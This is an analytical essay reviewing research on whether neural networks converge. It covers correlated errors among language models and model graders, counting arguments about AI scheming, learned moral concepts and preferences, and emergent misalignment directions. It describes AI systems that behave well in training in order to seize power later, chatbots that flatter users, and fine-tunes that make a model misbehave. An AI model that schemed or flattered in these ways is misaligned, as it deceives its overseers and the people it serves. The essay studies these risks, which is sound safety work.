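Another approach is to look for changes that a network ignores. *Metamers* are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. For example, a suitable mixture of red and green light looks like pure yellow light to most people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for artificial networks by adjusting an input until a network's activity at some layer matched its activity for a natural image or sound. People and other networks often couldn't recognise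 the results, which could look like noise even when the original network responded as it would to a photograph of a cat.

Inverted images are a form of metamer, so it makes sense that robustness helps with metamers too. In Klabunde and colleagues' summary of the findings, networks of the same architecture could recognise each other's metamers when these matched an early layer, and adversarial training made them better at it. But ordinary networks that agree on nearly every photograph can still differ greatly in what they ignore. Natural photographs rarely reveal these differences, because they seldom contain one sign of a cat without the others. The differences matter when an attacker searches for unusual inputs, or when a program generates images to maximise a network's score.

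### The same wrong answers

Large language models are expensive to retrain, but comparing the mistakes of existing ones is easy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers were the same.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If errors were random |
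|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after allowing for these factors. According to Kim and colleagues' fitted formula for HELM, two models from different companies would share a wrong answer 52% of the time if both were one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and 74% if both were one standard deviation above. They cite a study by Goel and colleagues that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

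The questions may explain part of this trend. As models improve, the questions that two of them both miss are increasingly those with a very plausible wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may choose the closer ones more often. Even so, whether a shared error comes from similar internals or from a plausible wrong option matters little to anyone who hopes that one model will catch another's mistakes.

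Counting only the questions that both models miss also hides how often they fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of identical wrong answers by the number of cases where at least one model is wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions out of 100, with only 2 in common, and give the same wrong answer to each of those 2. Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100%, while this one would be 2/38, or about 5%. The lower figure is a better guide to whether one model is useful as a check on the other.

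People usually consult several models because they expect the models' mistakes to cancel out. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, at least eight of them would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much less benefit from combining models. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

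At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the study concludes that the models collectively know the answers. The figure is weak evidence for this, because 15 random guesses would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions. The majority vote's poor result is better evidence that the errors are shared, though weaker models in the group may also have lowered it.

Averaging numerical scores runs into the same limit. If each of n models makes an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance

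σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then compared the models' ratings with their own human ratings. Pairs of models from different companies had errors with an average correlation of about 0.65. Averaging all 20 models' ratings would therefore cut the error variance by only about a third, rather than the 95% expected if the errors were independent. The true correlation may be lower, because any oddity in the human ratings counts as an error for every model.

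They also simulated a job market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing independently at random, an applicant has a 0.3% chance of getting no interview. When each firm picked one of the language models at random to rank applicants, about 20% got no interview, though some of them may have been a poor fit for the job. Convergence also had advantages when each firm could hire only one person. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers. Among the options that used language models, firms hired best with the latest ones, although these made more similar mistakes than models picked at random.

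Shared errors also cause problems when one model grades another, which is now common. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. In Kim and colleagues' data, graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Using a grader from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six of them, all four models were wrong, and where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample is too small for a reliable rate, but it shows that models from different companies can agree confidently on a wrong answer.

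## Whether learned values and moral concepts recur

Two language models can agree that an act is cruel and still differ in whether they will help someone commit it. Suppose two programs use identical copies of a network to score how good each possible action is, but one takes the highest-scoring action and the other takes the lowest. The copies would match perfectly on any similarity measure, yet the programs would do opposite things. Models could therefore converge on a concept of good without all being good. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the same point about people, who understand both selfishness and altruism but are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic.

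### Painting the barn red

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's motives will be accidents of its training. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and would most likely have a mixture of many such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI became smarter or gained more control over its surroundings.

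Their main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but most people have no drive to have as many children as possible, and most men don't donate to sperm banks. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same website, explains how such gaps between what selection favoured and what people want arise. Squirrels had to survive the winter before they had brains that could plan for it, so selection gave them an urge to hoard nuts. Human ancestors had to eat before they understood nutrition, so selection gave them a taste for sugar, which now does harm. Gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is why some chatbots flatter their users, since flattery also earned approval in training.

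*Human Values Are Contingent* extends the argument to kindness. It speculates that early humans predicted other people by using their own brains as a model, and that imagining someone else's pain made them feel some of it themselves. An AI that learns to predict people doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't predict them this way. Culture added further accidents, such as the role of Christian universalism in ending slavery.

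*unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, objects that all this rests on an analogy rather than a theory that data could refute. The analogy also combines a claim about brittleness, that learned drives will diverge from the training target, with a claim about contingency, that another run would have produced different drives. The squirrel example supports only the claim about brittleness. Jays hoard food too, and many animals like sugar, so these proxies seem fairly convergent. If human raters reward flattery, every network trained on their ratings should learn to flatter, whatever its random seed, just as every network trained on marked-up photographs of skin lesions should learn to look for ink. Kindness is a better example of contingency, but the account of its origin is a guess, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the real story is probably more complicated.

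### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith discusses a related argument, which doesn't rely on evolution, in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can later gain power for its own ends. The argument is that a schemer can score well with almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now, while an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

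Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on new problems, yet networks trained this way do generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that such bad solutions exist by deliberately training classifiers that fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training passed close to such networks and reached 98.5%.

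The mistake is to treat every function as equally likely. *counting arguments in ai safety*, an essay from May 2026, compares it to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. This probability is undefined until someone specifies how to pick the chord. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the disc.

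The best reply to Belrose and Pope is that they count functions when they should count programs. Steven Byrnes argued in the comments on their essay that counting and favouring simplicity amount to the same thing, because a simple specification leaves more bits free to take any value. For example, if a memory has 20,000 bits and a program for addition needs 1,000 of them, the other 19,000 can hold anything, so there are 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ versions of the program. Storing the 992 answers in a table takes about 14,200 bits. That leaves about 5,800 for everything else, including the program's answers to all other problems, so there are only about 2⁵⁸⁰⁰ versions. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will generalise.

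However, it doesn't make good goals more likely. A wrong rule for addition can fit the examples only by storing them, which uses up bits. A schemer with the wrong goal can work out the right answers as a means to its goal, so it doesn't need to store them. In that case, the training examples can't rule out any goal, and "helpfulness" is one entry in a long list of possible goals that also includes, in Byrnes's example, "aardvark" and "abacus". Picking the simplest goal wouldn't help either, since it is unlikely to be one people want.

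This defends the counting argument only for systems that can already plan far ahead and recognise that they are in training. Byrnes accepts that the argument is negligible evidence if that kind of scheming isn't a realistic possibility. He also grants that deception takes extra computation, which makes it less likely, though perhaps only slightly. Belrose and Pope reject the argument's assumption that a network has a separate slot that could hold any goal. They think that training shapes behaviour directly, and that goals are just how people describe the result.

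Another commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a network trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels. The experiment shows that a little varied data can correct a proxy, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, because a network that plays a simple video game isn't capable of scheming.

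The counting argument also doesn't imply that separate runs would end up with different goals. If training favours simple goals, they could all end up with the same bad one. In the discussion of *counting arguments in ai safety*, one commenter argued that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space of goals unless someone built in a great deal of specific information. The essay's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution reliably produces legs. He or she added that nobody really knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces harmless goals as reliably. Human text and feedback do contain a great deal of specific information about what people want, so the goals a network learns depend heavily on how training uses that information.

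### Sharks, dolphins and goodness

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that learners converge on a concept when they have similar data and face similar pressures, much as animals evolve similar bodies. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar shapes because they all had to swim fast and efficiently. But that shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, evolved a completely different shape in the same water. Some pressures on learners are nearly universal, since all computation uses resources. An apple has roughly 10²⁵ degrees of freedom at the atomic level, and treating it as one object with a position and a momentum avoids almost all the work of tracking them. Aliens should therefore have the concepts of objects and arithmetic too. Other concepts may require narrower conditions, such as the multi-resolution design that seemed to give image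 classifiers more human-like categories.

Under Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, convergence comes mainly from the structure of the world, while under the convergent abstraction view it comes from the learners' shared circumstances, of which the world's structure is only one. Agreement between today's similar systems fits both views, but the two differ on what should happen when the architecture or the training pressure changes.

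The essay applies this to Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model that some people believe has learned a fairly general concept of good. If that concept is natural, it should remain close to the human one as AI systems become more powerful. If training converges on it only under narrow conditions, it could match the human concept in almost every familiar case and still diverge from it under strong optimisation.

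Suppose people judge outcomes by a quantity x, while a machine scores them by x + 0.1y. If x and y vary independently and by equal amounts in ordinary life, the machine's scores have a correlation of 0.995 with people's judgements, and few tests would distinguish the two. Now suppose the machine can use each unit of effort to produce either 1 unit of x or 20 units of y. The first option scores 1 and the second scores 2, so the machine puts all its effort into y and produces nothing that people value.

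One commenter objected that the distinction between natural and convergent concepts is unclear. If the only pressures required are to predict well and use resources efficiently, nearly every learner shares them, and it makes little difference whether one attributes the concepts to the world or to the learners. The commenter still guessed that "good" isn't a natural abstraction. Another commenter defended the distinction, arguing that whether things form a cluster depends on how one measures similarity. For example, colours that are close together in one colour system can be far apart in another. Natural abstractions would therefore need a privileged measure of similarity, while convergent ones need only learners that happen to use similar measures. Defenders of natural abstractions replied that information theory avoids the choice of measure, and the two sides did not agree.

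A third commenter suggested that human moral instincts are adaptations of an intelligent primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated members. If so, human cultures could converge on a concept of "good" that intelligent insects might not share. Because a language model learns from human writing, it might acquire this concept without the instincts that make people act on it.

### Shared moral concepts and shared mistakes

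Language models seem to organise moral concepts in similar ways. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which divides morality into a few basic concerns, such as care and sanctity. It finds a direction in the model's activity for each concern. These directions have something in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. The pattern held for models of different sizes and architectures. It didn't match moral psychology's usual division between concerns that protect individuals and those that bind groups together, so the models had not simply reproduced that scheme.

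Some of the recurring structure is wrong. *Value Entanglement* (2026) asked models and people to rate sentences for how moral and how grammatical they were. People's two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Many open models, with between 4 and 72 billion weights, gave lower moral ratings to sentences with worse grammar, but the closed commercial models largely did not. Several separately trained models had therefore learned to confuse grammar with morality, which could matter if a program used their ratings to choose between texts.

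### Preferences that grow more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured preferences instead of concepts. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave 18 open and 5 proprietary language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since models' answers vary. They then gave each outcome a utility with mean μ and variance σ², chosen so that the formula

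P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

fitted the answers as well as possible. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Their preferences were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between models' lists of utilities rose substantially with scale, across different families of models. On 150 proposals for US policy, most models clustered together on the political left. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data drives the convergence.

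Part of the trend could come from noise. If two sets of preferences have a true correlation of ρ, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variance in each measurement that aren't noise, the measured correlation is about

ρ√(r₁r₂).

With ρ = 0.8, two erratic small models with r = 0.5 would score 0.4, and two steady large ones with r = 0.9 would score 0.72. Cosine similarity behaves similarly. Measured agreement would therefore rise with scale even if the underlying preferences were equally similar at every size.

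It is also unclear how far the answers reflect what drives the models' behaviour. Swapping the order of the options corrects for one kind of instability, because a model that always answers "A" is then scored as indifferent, but changes in wording or context could still affect the answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models' judgements of concrete cases didn't match their abstract principles, and in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. If large models all predict the same answer that a questioner expects, they will agree on a standard set of questions whether or not they share any motives.

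Mazeika and colleagues partly address this by also asking open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had given the highest utility more than 60% of the time. So the preferences carry over from multiple choice to free answers, though naming a painting has no consequences for the model.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found the opposite trend. It tested models from most major providers with questions based on Haidt's moral foundations theory. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from a nationally representative sample of people, and these differences grew with capability. The two results may be compatible, because models could agree on which outcomes are better while giving different weight to the reasons, as voters often do. Even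 so, anyone claiming that more capable models generally have more similar values needs to explain both results.

### Directions for bad behaviour

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* come closer to showing what drives a model's behaviour, because they change that behaviour. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, and it begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried to avoid this by varying the learning schedule for one such dataset. It found no strong runs that fitted the narrow examples equally well but behaved better in general, so the wider misbehaviour doesn't seem to come from one particular schedule.

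To compare models internally, researchers look for a direction v that separates their activity on misaligned responses from their activity on aligned ones. They can then remove, or *ablate*, that direction from the model's activity h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v,

where v has length 1. If the model then behaves better, the direction contributed to the misbehaviour. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different datasets had very similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Two random directions in a list of 5,000 numbers would typically have a cosine of about 0.01. A direction from one model could also reduce misbehaviour in others.

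The similarity depended on the datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* repeated the comparison with training data other than bad advice, and the directions diverged. One test used a version of the language model Olmo trained on bad medical advice. Ablating that model's own misalignment direction reduced its misbehaviour, but ablating the direction found in a version trained on insecure code significantly increased it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject was often a bad tutor in others, but changing the task sharply reduced the effect, even within similar subjects. "Misalignment" therefore seems to cover several internal changes, some of which recur across datasets.

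*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the misalignment direction back to individual attention heads. Differently fine-tuned models shared three locations, and activity at these locations in one model could replace the activity in another, though only partly. This is evidence of a common mechanism, but the test used fixed responses.

When such fine-tunes start from the same model, they are more like the models in subliminal learning, which also share a starting point, than like separately trained networks. Much of what they share may have been present before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found that a model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

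A stricter test compares models with different origins. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this with small models from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral). Their layers have different widths, so it fits a linear map from one model's activity to another's, uses the map to translate a direction from the first model, and intervenes in the second model with the result. The controls include random directions, which test whether any disturbance of the right size would change behaviour, and models fine-tuned on secure code, which test whether training on any kind of code would.

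Successful transfer between families would not show why the models share a direction for bad behaviour. Developers train these models on much of the same web text, which includes many stories about villains and bad advisers. They then turn the models into helpful assistants using similar methods, which teach much the same contrast between good and bad answers. Two models could therefore share the direction because they learned the same stock character from the same stories. If ablating the direction improves behaviour, then the direction affects what the model writes and does not merely detect that character. But these experiments test short answers to prompts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what a much more capable system would do once it could reshape its own surroundings.
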